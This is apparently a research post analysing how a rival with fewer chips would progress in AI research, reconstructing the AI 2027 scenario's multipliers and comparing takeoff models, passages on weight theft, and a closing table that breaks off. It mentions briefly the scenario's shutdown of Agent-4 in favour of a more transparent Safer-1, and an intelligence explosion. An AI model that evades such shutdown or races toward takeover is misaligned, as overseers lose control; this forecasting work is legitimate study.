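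Ho and Whitfill's spending figure leads to a sceptical conclusion even without a hard cap. In the Cobb–Douglas case with a compute weight of two-thirds, growth in labour counts for only a third as much, which lowers all their estimates of the returns to software research to below 1, the level at which progress starts to speed itself up. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each makes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answer about doubling both would be the most useful for comparing rivals because it directly tests the assumption of constant returns.

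### How a smaller project should divide its chips

A laboratory can also use the spending rule to divide its research chips between running copies and running experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the best share for copies is their exponent divided by the sum of both exponents. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply exponents of 0.32 for copies and 0.40 for experiments, so copies should get 44% of the research chips.

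Dean's compute forecast gives them much less, and their part shrinks as the share for experiments rises every quarter.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies, share of all compute | Experiments, share of all compute | Copies' part of the two | Share a half-sized follower needs to match both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 14% | 30% | 40% |
| Second | 6% | 21% | 22% | 54% |
| Third | 6% | 28% | 18% | 68% |
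| Fourth | 6% | 35% | 15% | 82% |

Dean keeps the copies' share at 6% because a larger share would leave too much research labour and too few chips for experiments. For this to be the best division at the end of the year, 1% more copies must speed up research only about a sixth as much as 1% more experiments. With a compute exponent of 0.40, that puts the exponent for additional copies near 0.07, far below the average of 0.32. Both figures can hold if the last copies add much less than the first. Having half as many copies would then slow a follower by only about 5%, and nearly all of its disadvantage would come from running fewer experiments.

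Choosing the wrong division has a fairly small effect on research speed. If the exponents were 0.32 and 0.40, moving from Dean's division to the best one would speed up research by about 3% in the first quarter and 20% in the last. An error of that size matters less to a follower than whether s is 0.5 or 0.67.

With constant returns and the same AI, a large project and a small one should split their chips between AI copies and experiments in the same proportions. A follower with many good human researchers should run fewer copies and more experiments, because its people already supply some of the labour. A follower with weaker AI should put a larger share of its chips into copies if labour and experiments are complements. If each of its copies does a fifth as much work as the leader's, the best ratio of chips for copies to chips for experiments rises by about 30% at ρ = −0.2 and 60% at ρ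 = −0.4.

A Chinese project would probably run its researcher copies on Huawei chips, which are harder to train on, and save its Nvidia chips for experiments. If it has few Nvidia chips, it could be further behind the leader in experiments than in total compute.

Very little is known about how real companies divide their chips. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much leading companies spend on running AI for research. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been below 1% at the start of the year, and it could now be anywhere from a small fraction to most of the total.

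The follower's best option is to move chips from other uses to research, but this gets harder as the leader devotes a larger share of its own compute to research. By the end of 2027, a project with half the leader's compute would have to use 82% of its chips to match the leader's copies and experiments, leaving only 18% for everything else.

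## Setting the follower's multiplier in AI 2027

In August 2027 OpenBrain's AI gives it a multiplier of 25 and DeepCent's gives it 10. The 25 rests on a staged estimate and a handful of interviews, but the 10 has no published derivation. *AI 2027* gives no formula for it in the text or footnotes. In their takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a rule for defining a rival's multiplier but never calculate one. Dean's compute forecast lists multipliers for the leading company only: 4, 10, 50 and 2,000 for the four quarters of 2027. Anyone who wants to test how different chip shares would affect DeepCent therefore has to reconstruct the 10 first.

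### Rebuilding the 10x from the chip shortage

DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute, so s is 0.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an exponent of about 0.40 for experiment compute and 0.32 for researcher copies. From these values, we can calculate how fast DeepCent's research would go if its AI were as good as OpenBrain's.

| | Calculation | DeepCent's speed relative to OpenBrain's (k) |
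|---|---|---|
| Half the experiment compute | 0.5^0.40 | 0.76 |
| Half the copies as well | 0.5^(0.40 + 0.32) | 0.61 |
| "Half the pace", as stated in the story | | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the two multipliers | 10 ÷ 25 | 0.40 |

The chip shortage alone gives 0.61, which is fairly close to "half the pace". Reducing 0.61 to 0.50 takes an additional factor of 0.82, and reducing it to 0.40 takes 0.66. The obvious source of this additional slowdown is DeepCent's weaker models. In August, DeepCent is working with a further-trained version of the stolen Agent-2, while OpenBrain has Agent-3 and is about to have Agent-4.

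A factor of 0.66 is a modest penalty for that. Kokotajlo and Lifland think research would go 2.5 times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. An AI workforce that missed a little less than half of this gain, on a multiplicative scale, would do research 0.66 times as fast as one that got all of it.

The follower's smaller number of chips can explain the 0.40 only if its weaker AI models also slow its research. For half the chips alone to cut speed to 0.40, the two exponents would have to add up to 1.32, which means that doubling a project's chips would make its research 2.5 times faster. None of the models of research speed discussed so far has returns that high.

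"Half the pace" is harder to interpret because several explanations fit it. With constant returns and equally good AI, k equals s, which is exactly 0.5. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents, k is 0.5 if DeepCent's AI is slightly weaker. A third explanation comes from a footnote by the AI Futures Project, which puts 60% of China's compute at DeepCent's main site and another 15% elsewhere, where DeepCent uses it for "lower-stakes applications". That totals 75%, whereas in the main text "almost all" of China's compute works for DeepCent. If DeepCent has 7.5% of the world's compute instead of 10%, s falls to 0.375 and k to 0.49, even with equally good AI.

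### What the two multipliers compare

The supplement defines the multipliers of 10 and 25 as comparisons of AI systems, each used with OpenBrain's projected staff and chips. DeepCent's 10x means that OpenBrain, with those resources, would work ten times as fast using DeepCent's models as it would without AI. It doesn't measure how much the models speed up DeepCent's own scientists. The discussion above instead treats 10 and 25 as the speeds at which the two projects actually work.

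Without a fixed baseline, the multiplier would change even if the AI had not. If a company with a multiplier of 25 dismissed half of its researchers, and the exponent of 0.32 applies to people too, the human-only company it is compared with would become 20% slower and the multiplier would rise to 31. Adding chips has a similar effect, because AI can use them to run more copies of itself and human staff can't. Doubling the chips makes the automated company 1.65 times as fast but the human-only company only 1.32 times as fast, so the multiplier again rises from 25 to 31.

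Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fixed baseline the "least bad solution" they found. They acknowledge that it makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company's situation. For a follower this is a serious drawback, since its particular situation is that it has fewer chips. To get DeepCent's real speed, a forecaster has to apply the chip shortage separately:

k = (10 ÷ 25) × 0.61 = 0.24

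Third, each multiplier could compare a project with its own human staff working on its own chips, which is probably how most people would understand the term. If both companies have equally good staffs, DeepCent's humans alone would work at 0.76 times the speed of OpenBrain's, because they have half the experiment compute. Multiplying 0.76 by 0.4 gives a k of 0.30.

The three interpretations also differ in what DeepCent's multiplier would be if it had OpenBrain's AI and its own chips.

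| What the multipliers describe | DeepCent's multiplier with OpenBrain's AI | k implied by 10 and 25 | Share of the slowdown due to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI systems, on OpenBrain's staff and chips (the supplement's definition) | 25 | 0.24 | 35% |
| Each project compared with its own human staff and chips | 20 | 0.30 | 42% |
| Actual speeds, compared with OpenBrain's human staff | 15 | 0.40 | 54% |

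The last column divides DeepCent's slowdown between chips and weaker AI on a logarithmic scale. AI 2027 describes the slower pace as "mainly due to the compute deficit", but chips are the larger cause only under the actual-speed interpretation, where their share is slightly more than half.

One calculation does support the supplement's definition. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's staged estimate, making every AI researcher as good as the company's best contributes a factor of 2.5 to the total of 26. Without that step the total is about 10, so by the supplement's own arithmetic, an AI as fast and as numerous as OpenBrain's but only as skilled as a typical researcher there would have a multiplier of about 10. This may be a coincidence, but it shows that 10 is a sensible figure for an AI somewhat worse than a superhuman AI researcher.

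### The rival's speed month by month

*AI 2027* gives DeepCent a multiplier at only two points, August 2027 and February 2028. DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain can be used to estimate the months between. In August DeepCent is two months behind, and its 10x multiplier matches OpenBrain's in June. If the same rule holds later, DeepCent's multiplier in any month is OpenBrain's from two or three months before. The table marks these estimates as "implied". The other figures come from *AI 2027* and its supplements.

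| Month | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2026 | 1.5 | Not given | About six months behind |
| March 2027 | 4 | Not given | Has had Agent-2 for a month |
| June 2027 | 10 | Not given | Still receiving algorithmic secrets from a spy |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | Two months behind, at half the pace |
| September 2027 | 50 | About 16 (implied) | Two months behind |
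| October 2027 | 70 | About 25 (implied) | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | 250 | About 25 (implied) | Three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Above 20 | Similar to OpenBrain's | Level, with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | 200 | 150 | Close behind |

In the race ending, the ratio of the follower's multiplier to OpenBrain's falls from 0.4 in August to 0.1 in November, although the follower slips only one more month behind. By then, OpenBrain's multiplier is rising so fast that a rival a few months behind has far less capable AI.

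In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain deliberately gives up its lead by replacing Agent-4, which speeds up research by a factor of 70, with Safer-1, a more transparent model that speeds it up by only a factor of 20. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and then gets the pooled American chips, which give it five times DeepCent's compute.

#### Which interpretation fits the story

The passage about August fits actual speeds best. In a story full of round numbers, "half the pace" could describe a k of 0.40, but not one of 0.24.

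The lags are less decisive. To stay exactly two months behind, a follower has to match the leader's speed from two months earlier, so DeepCent would need an actual speed of 10x in August. Under the supplement's definition, it would reach only about 6x. It would then cover about 0.6 months of OpenBrain's earlier progress each month, and the gap would grow to 2.4 months in September, 2.8 in October and 3.2 in November. In the story, the gap is two, two and three months. The 2.8 for October is too high, but DeepCent's growing chip stock would lower it somewhat, and the story's figures are in whole months. If the multipliers were actual speeds, the gap in November would still be two months rather than the story's three.

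The actual-speed interpretation is much harder to reconcile with the figures for February 2028. DeepCent has a fifth of OpenBrain's compute by then, so even with equally good AI it would work at only 0.31 (0.2^0.72) of OpenBrain's speed, or about 63x. For DeepCent's multiplier of 150 to be its actual speed, its AI would have to be more than twice as useful for research as OpenBrain's, but in the story it is slightly worse. Comparing each project with its own human staff doesn't explain the 150 either, because DeepCent's multiplier with OpenBrain's AI would still be only 120.

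The supplement's definition avoids this problem because it allows multipliers of 150 and 200 for two AI systems of nearly equal quality, whatever chips they run on. DeepCent's actual speed would then be about 47x. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, slow it by another 40%, to about 28x. That makes k about 0.14, if we ignore the smaller slowdown that Chinese attacks cause at OpenBrain.

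A project working at seven times its rival's speed should pull away quickly, yet in the story OpenBrain "slowly gains a lead". This may be partly because OpenBrain spends much of the winter making its models transparent and safe, while DeepCent settles for a quick alignment strategy that it hopes will barely reduce performance. It is also possible that nobody calculated DeepCent's speed for this part of the story.

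An earlier passage also treats the multiplier as a property of the AI. In early 2026, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5, China could increase its research speed by nearly 50% if it stole Agent-1. Agent-1 would give China almost the same percentage gain as it gives OpenBrain, even though China starts from a slower pace.

So the supplement's definition fits the story as a whole better than actual speeds do, although actual speeds fit August better. Most likely, 10, 25, 150 and 200 all describe AI systems, and "half the pace" is a separate judgement about speed. A forecaster who combined the August multipliers with the chip shares would get a k of 0.24, about half the story's figure. Going from 0.40 to 0.24 has the same effect as halving DeepCent's chips a second time, so any forecast that gives a rival's multiplier should specify whose chips it assumes.

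### Whether more human talent could make up for fewer chips

These calculations assume the two projects have human staffs of equal size and quality. Some readers of *AI 2027* objected that China might have many more good researchers, since it has four times America's population and produces twice as many STEM PhDs.

The AI Futures Project gave three replies. First, algorithmic secrets leak, so neither country can stay far ahead on ideas. Second, if there is a gap in algorithms, America is probably ahead. Third, chips limit research so tightly that even a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would hardly matter. To support this, the group cites its 25x estimate for a vast AI workforce and notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. It also isn't sure that China has any such talent advantage, because America attracts researchers from all over the world.

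The 25x multiplier is a poor guide to the value of extra people, because most of it comes from AI researchers thinking 30 times faster and being as good as the best human. Hiring more people of the same quality only adds parallel labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland give parallel labour an exponent of 0.32, so doubling the number of researchers would increase speed by 25%, and quadrupling it would increase speed by 56%.

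Those gains are small compared with 25x, but DeepCent only needs to make up for having half of OpenBrain's chips, which before automation reduces its speed by only 24%. The table shows the result for three sets of exponents, based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute's share of research spending, and OpenAI's six-to-one spending ratio. The last two sets assume constant returns, so each exponent equals the input's share of spending.

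| Exponents for compute and people | k with half the chips and equal talent | With twice the talent | With four times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.32 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 (research spending) | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.86 and 0.14 (OpenAI's total spending) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The AI Futures Project's numbers imply that a follower with four times the leader's talent and half its chips would do research faster than the leader as long as humans did the work. With twice the talent, it would be nearly as fast. The reply works only with the six-to-one spending ratio, which probably overstates how much chips matter for research, because OpenAI also uses its compute to serve customers.

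The reply is stronger when the chip deficit is larger. Before China merges its companies, s is closer to 0.2 than to 0.5. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents, a Chinese company with a fifth of the leader's chips would work at about 82% of the leader's speed if it had four times the leader's talent, and at about 66% if it had twice the talent.

Automation is the main reason the talent advantage disappears. In December 2027, in the slowdown ending, AIs do all the research in both countries, so DeepCent can no longer make up for a lack of chips with brilliant people, as DeepSeek once did. Having four times as many human researchers adds almost nothing to a workforce of hundreds of thousands of better and faster AI copies. With half the chips, k is then back at 0.61 before any penalty for weaker AI.

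That change takes longer than the reply suggests, and it happens later for the follower than for the leader. In June 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 10, removing all of its human researchers would still slow research by 50%. DeepCent's AI reaches the same level in August, so its researchers should matter about as much then as OpenBrain's did in June. A fourfold talent advantage could therefore raise DeepCent's speed that summer, though probably by much less than 56%. Only the few people with the best judgement about which experiments to run still contribute at that stage, so a larger population helps only if it supplies more of them.

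Leaks aren't a reason to favour chips over talent either. If each country quickly learns what the other has discovered, a lead in algorithms is hard to keep whether it came from better researchers or from more experiments. In the story, this leak ends in August, when American investigators catch the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain.

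## Running the comparison in formal takeoff models

Formal takeoff models calculate a project's research speed from its chips, staff and software, so a forecaster can enter a smaller chip stock and see what changes. *AI 2027* has no equation connecting DeepCent's multiplier to its chips.

These models describe either a single project or a whole economy, so they don't include a follower. The follower speeds below are new calculations from the models' equations, not results their creators reported. Each calculation assumes that the follower has half the leader's compute (s = 0.5), divides it in the same way, and starts with equally efficient software.

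### How the AI Futures Model turns chips into progress

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 divides the leader's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and AI coders. It then calculates progress in four steps:

1. AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, and human coders move to the rest. Work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another (ρ = −2), so the tasks that AI can't do hold up the others. Total coding labour gets an exponent of 0.5 for the diminishing returns to parallel work.
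2. A CES function combines coding labour with experiment compute, which has its own exponent of 0.65. The two are slight complements, with a ρ of about −0.155.
3. The result is multiplied by research taste, averaged over the project's human and AI researchers. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher.
4. Software efficiency grows in proportion to this research effort, divided by a term that rises as ideas get harder to find.

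Software efficiency times training compute gives "effective compute", the amount of compute that today's methods would need to train an equally capable model. More effective compute lets AI do more coding tasks and gives it better research taste, which speeds up further improvements in software efficiency.

Suppose AI does 90% of the coding at negligible cost. Human coders then concentrate on the remaining tenth, and total coding labour rises 32-fold. The exponent of 0.5 reduces this to 5.6-fold, while the number of chips for experiments stays the same. If unlimited coding labour would make research at most 15 times faster, the ceiling Lifland gave AXRP, the 5.6-fold increase makes it only 1.7 times faster.

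METR's simpler version of the model gives almost the same results. It has eight parameters instead of 33, combines labour and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function, and allows no substitution between tasks. The table uses the middle of METR's parameter ranges.

| Share of tasks automated | Research speed, AI Futures Model, before any gain in taste | Research speed, METR's version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2x | 1.2x |
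| 90% | 1.7x | 1.6x |
| 99% | 2.7x | 2.7x |

*AI 2027* gives a superhuman coder a multiplier of 5. The ceiling of 15 is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 2 to about 200, but even a ceiling of 200 would only raise the 1.7x to about 2.5x.

With Lifland's median parameters, the superhuman coder arrives five years later than in the version of the old model in which AI's time horizon (the length of the coding tasks it can handle) grows ever faster. About two of those years come from weaker automation effects. The old model assumed that a permanent 2x speed-up in research would double the growth rate of software forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. It also overestimated the speed-up from AI partway to the milestone, and a bug caused about half of that error. Slower growth in the leader's chips and staff, adding experiment compute to the model, and changes to other parameters account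 for about a year each.

Research taste matters more once AI does all the coding. Replacing an ordinary mix of human researchers with AIs that have a top researcher's taste would make each experiment about 3.4 times as valuable. Combined with the 2.7x from 99% automation, this would make research about 9 times faster. With unlimited coding labour, research would be about 50 times faster. *AI 2027*'s figure of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher lies between these. However, to reach the new model's milestone of that name, an AI only has to match the best humans, without being 30 times faster and more numerous.

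#### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* bases its forecast mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x speed-up in mid-2026, a 20x speed-up for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus 1. That difference takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which again gives a date in the first half of 2028.

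The same update changed the takeoff part of the model. Earlier versions let a project benefit from better algorithms immediately, but a project has to train a new AI system before it gets most of the gains. The model now simulates the leader's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

### Half the chips in the AI Futures Model

A follower that runs the same AI as the leader has the same research taste, because the model averages taste over researchers and running fewer copies doesn't lower the average. Having fewer chips reduces only the follower's coding labour and experiments. With half the leader's chips, the follower has 71% of the leader's coding labour (0.5^0.5) and gets 64% of the effect from experiment compute (0.5^0.65), after diminishing returns. Together these give a k of about 0.66.

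"Equally efficient software" can also mean that the follower knows the leader's algorithms but trains its own model. With half the training compute, it has half the effective compute. Under Lifland's December parameters, each doubling of effective compute produces 0.248 doublings of taste, so the follower's AI has 84% of the taste of the leader's AI (0.5^0.248) and k falls to about 0.55.

| Compute ratio, s | k with the leader's AI | k with the leader's algorithms and a model trained on the follower's own chips |
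|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The last column shows why access to a finished model helps a follower more when it has very few chips. At s = 0.1, having the leader's model instead of only its algorithms raises research speed by about 80%, compared with 20% at s = 0.5. The column doesn't include a further loss that arises because weaker models are also worse at coding.

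These figures leave out the delay from retraining. A follower with half the chips takes twice as long to complete a training run of the same size, so it waits longer before its discoveries improve its own AI researchers. It could train a smaller model in the same time, but that model would again have worse research taste.

A LessWrong post, *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, models a similar case in which a project loses nine-tenths of its chips. In its calculation, the slowdown comes almost entirely from having less compute for experiments, and the loss of labour matters less as automation nears completion. The post assumes that the project never has to restart training from scratch. If it did, the cut would slow it down more.

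#### The secret project in AI 2040

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, China secretly breaks the agreement to delay superintelligence and continues with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has around 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research and development.

The secret project takes more than ten years to do what a racing project would do in about one. Some readers found this baffling, because nearly all research in the scenario is public. The group explains that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little of it. It adds that the agreement favours progress through larger training runs over better algorithms, partly to limit what leaks to projects like this one.

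The model's exponents support a delay of that size. Suppose a racing leader had the same 20% share of the world's compute as OpenBrain, which would be 40 million H100-equivalents. The secret project's s would then be 0.0125. With an exponent of 0.65, its k would be about 0.06, so it would need about 17 years to do a year of the leader's research. Published research would shorten this, while training its own models on so few chips would lengthen it. This extreme case doesn't test the figure for s = 0.5, because lowering the exponent from 0.65 to 0.40 would cut the 17 years to less than six but raise k at s = 0.5 only from 0.64 to 0.76.

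### Davidson's model and Forethought's simulation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model started from the amount of compute needed to train an AI that could do all human work. Davidson estimated what smaller amount of effective compute would be enough for 20% of tasks, and modelled how automation would speed up progress between the two points. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* uses three CES functions to describe the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research, each with capital, labour and effective compute as inputs.

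According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model with newer data moves its median forecast for artificial general intelligence from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The model describes an economy, so it has no natural way to represent a single project like DeepCent. If chips supply all the inputs to software research, Davidson's exponent of 0.7 gives a follower with half the leader's chips a k of 0.62. If the follower also had to build its own chips, the hardware part of the model would add a second disadvantage, but that would take years to have much effect.

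Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, concentrates on what happens after AI has automated all AI research. It holds compute fixed and uses three main parameters:

| Parameter | Range | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 times | How much faster software improves right after full automation |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | Whether progress then speeds up or slows down |
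| Distance to limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency | When progress has to stop |

Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so 6 to 16 orders of magnitude amount to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Forethought runs the model many times with randomly drawn parameter values, treating every doubling within a range as equally likely. It concludes that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

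A much cruder calculation gives the same figure. Suppose software supplies half of normal progress and grows at a constant rate (r = 1). Three years of total progress take one year if software improves six times faster than before. If the initial speed-up is between 2 and 32, with equal weight on each doubling, the chance that it is at least 6 is 60%. The match is partly luck, since r varies widely in the full simulation, but it suggests that much of the result depends on the initial speed-up. Estimates of that speed-up involve the same kind of guesswork as *AI 2027*'s multipliers.

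Compute affects the follower's initial speed-up but not r or the limits, which are properties of software research itself. If λ = 0.6 applies to all research input, a follower with half the leader's chips has a k of 0.66. It needs the leader's equivalent of a ninefold speed-up to make three years of progress in one, and in the crude calculation the chance of that is about 45%. If λ applies only to labour, k is 0.57 and the chance is 40%.

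### What r does to a rival

If r is 1.2, doubling the total research effort so far makes software 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2). The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of total effort takes less time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last unless the project gets more chips.

The models use different parameters for this feedback, but most of these parameters can be converted to the same ratio, which is the time one doubling of the research multiplier takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, with compute fixed. In the simplest version of the equations, this ratio is 2^(1/r − 1).

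| Estimate | r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast | 1.56–2.77 | 0.78–0.64 |
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| The same, if labour gets a weight of only one-third | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| Forethought, median | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's December 2025 parameters | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| The same, with Lifland's mid-2026 taste estimates | 0.91 | 1.07 |
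| The same, with Kokotajlo's taste estimates | 1.19 | 0.89 |

The high values of r for *AI 2027* have a weak basis. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked backwards to them from an estimate of how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project now calls this method crude.

Forethought starts from past trends in how much compute it takes to reach the same performance, then adjusts the result upward because better software also makes AI more capable on the same compute. The AI Futures Project objects that this converts every improvement into extra parallel workers, which it considers a less natural unit than research taste. In its own model, progress speeds itself up if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's December parameters, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by 0.248 doublings and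 the difficulty of further progress by 0.315 doublings. The ratio of the two is the 0.79 in the table.

That was the median case. In 38% of simulations, taste alone made each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

The last two rows scale the December figures by newer estimates of taste. In mid-2026, after seeing results from an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimate of a top researcher's advantage over the median from 3.7x to 4x, and his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves by about a tenth. Kokotajlo already assumed faster improvement. Moderate disagreements about taste are therefore enough to move r above or below 1.

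The value of r determines how the follower's k changes after the moment when both projects have equally good software, but not what k is at that moment. The table shows a leader with an initial speed-up of 8 and a follower with half the chips, using Forethought's λ of 0.6 and leaving out the limits.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes three years' worth of progress in | 6.5 months | 16 months |
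| Follower's progress by then | 1.7 years' worth | 2.3 years' worth |
| k at the start | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| k at the end | 0.49 | 0.85 |

When r is above 1, the leader's better software speeds up its research more than the harder problems slow it down, so the follower's relative speed falls even though it still has half the chips. When r is below 1, the follower's easier problems more than make up for its less efficient researchers, and its relative speed rises.

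In both cases the follower takes about 1.5 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, because in these equations having fewer chips slows the leader's history by a constant factor. A forecaster can therefore ignore r when comparing how long the two projects take to reach a level from the same starting point, but needs it to work out how far apart their AIs will be on a particular day.

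These results assume that neither project adds chips. In the AI Futures Model, compute keeps growing during takeoff, which is one reason even simulations with an r below 1 often reach superintelligence within a few years. With Lifland's December parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A follower with poor access to chip factories would gain less from all three than the leader.

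### GATE and models driven by investment

Epoch's GATE uses a method similar to Davidson's. It estimates the compute needed to train an AI that can do all tasks, and links research spending to software improvements. With its median parameters, it predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

A software-only explosion is less likely in GATE than in Forethought's simulation, because GATE relies on investment and has a much lower ceiling on how efficient software can become. A takeoff that would continue for many orders of magnitude in Forethought's simulation reaches GATE's ceiling early.

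The AI Futures Project replies that GATE's creators don't claim it models the period after full automation well, and that the same is true of Davidson's 2023 model. This is a reasonable reply, because if a takeoff lasts only months, budgets may change little while AI researchers become much faster, and a model built around budgets will miss most of that speedup. But the reply doesn't establish that the ceiling is too low, which depends on how much more efficient AI software can become.

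Entering a follower's budget into such a model can also give misleading results if the forecaster doesn't first adjust for the higher price the follower may pay for chips. If the exponent on research spending is between 0.6 and 1, a follower with half the leader's budget has a k between 0.66 and 0.50. But at the 60% markup that Chinese companies paid under export controls, a project with half the leader's chips might have spent 80% as much as the leader. With an exponent of 0.6, using its spending would give a k of 0.87, while using its chips would give 0.66.

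*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses compute in place of money and makes the growth of AI's time horizon proportional to the growth of compute. In this model, a follower that always has half the leader's chips will eventually improve as fast as the leader, because its stock of chips grows at the same rate. It falls behind at first, until its research problems are easier than the leader's by enough to make up for having fewer chips. If the ratio of the effect of research effort to the effect of rising difficulty is 1.4, as Epoch estimated for image recognition, the gap stops growing when the follower's software is 38% as efficient as the leader's (0.5^1.4).

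In a model where chips drive progress and better software doesn't feed back into research, only a change in s can make the gap grow without limit. A small k today therefore doesn't always mean that the leader keeps pulling away.

### How far the models agree

| Model | Assumption about the follower | k with half the chips and equally efficient software |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model | Runs the leader's AI | 0.66 |
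| AI Futures Model | Trains its own AI | 0.55 |
| METR's version | Has an equal human staff and equally automated research | 0.54–0.70 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Gets all research inputs from chips | 0.62 |
| Forethought | λ applies to all research input | 0.66 |
| Forethought | λ applies to labour only | 0.57 |
| Investment-driven model such as GATE | Has half the leader's budget, with an exponent between 0.6 and 1 | 0.50–0.66 |

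METR's range, unlike the others, comes from a model in which human researchers always do the bottleneck tasks. The number of AI copies therefore doesn't matter, and a follower is slower only because it runs fewer experiments.

The models differ on whether takeoff would last months or years, or stall, but in all of them the follower moves at between 50% and 70% of the leader's speed. The "half the pace" in *AI 2027* is at the lower end of that range, and the 0.61 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents is near the middle. Most of the differences between the models affect both projects equally. The rest come from the combined exponent on compute, which ranges only from about 0.5 to 1.

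The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates aren't independent. METR describes its parameter values as educated guesses based on other timeline models and asking around. If the real exponent were 0.3, a follower with half the chips would work at 81% of the leader's speed, and all these models would be wrong in the same direction.

They also simplify by describing one actor at a time, with no competitor in the equations, although Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that no single company was likely to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*. When a forecaster runs the equations twice, once for each project, the follower improves only through its own research and gains nothing from the leader's discoveries.

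## Allowing for stolen, copied and openly released models

In practice, trailing projects learn a good deal from the leader by hiring its researchers, reading its papers and training on its models' answers. In the *AI 2027* scenario, they also steal its weights. The formal takeoff models leave all of this out, so a forecaster has to add it separately.

### What a stolen model brings with it

Weights contain the results of training, so a thief gets the coding skill and research taste of the leader's model at once, without paying for the training run. In the scenario, training Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A company with 100,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would need about three years to complete that run.

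Stealing a model's weights doesn't give a project the chips to run them. A thief with half of OpenBrain's compute has to run fewer copies or fewer experiments than OpenBrain, and its relative speed, k, is about 0.61 under Kokotajlo and Lifland's exponents, even with identical AI. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, ran into a similar limit with its own model. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that within 48 hours of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company was close to the capacity of its chips and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

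Weights also don't include the data, code and methods that produced them. The thief can train the stolen model further and use it to help rediscover the methods, but unless spies supply the methods too, the thief will start its next model with its own older techniques.

### Agent-1 and Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, and stealing it would raise China's research speed by "nearly 50%". The footnote to this second figure gives no calculation and instead describes how OpenBrain cites the dangers of automated AI research as a reason to keep the public uninformed, which opens a gap between its internal and public models.

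The figure makes sense if AI assistants need few chips. Suppose OpenBrain runs its assistants on 1% of its compute. A Chinese project with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute could run as many on 5% of its own. If it took those chips evenly from everything else, it would lose about 2% of its research speed, leaving a net gain of 47%. This assumes that China's own models hardly help its researchers yet. If those models already made research 10% faster, Agent-1 would add only 36%.

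Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's research speed in January 2027, and China steals it in February. DeepCent's own models, about six months behind, would probably have given it a speed multiplier between 1.5 and 2, so the theft raises its speed by 50–100%, before any loss from running fewer copies. This is a bigger increase than stealing Agent-1 would have given, but the advantage doesn't last as long because OpenBrain is now improving its AI much faster.

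| Date of theft | Leader's multiplier | Time until the leader's multiplier doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 10–12 months |
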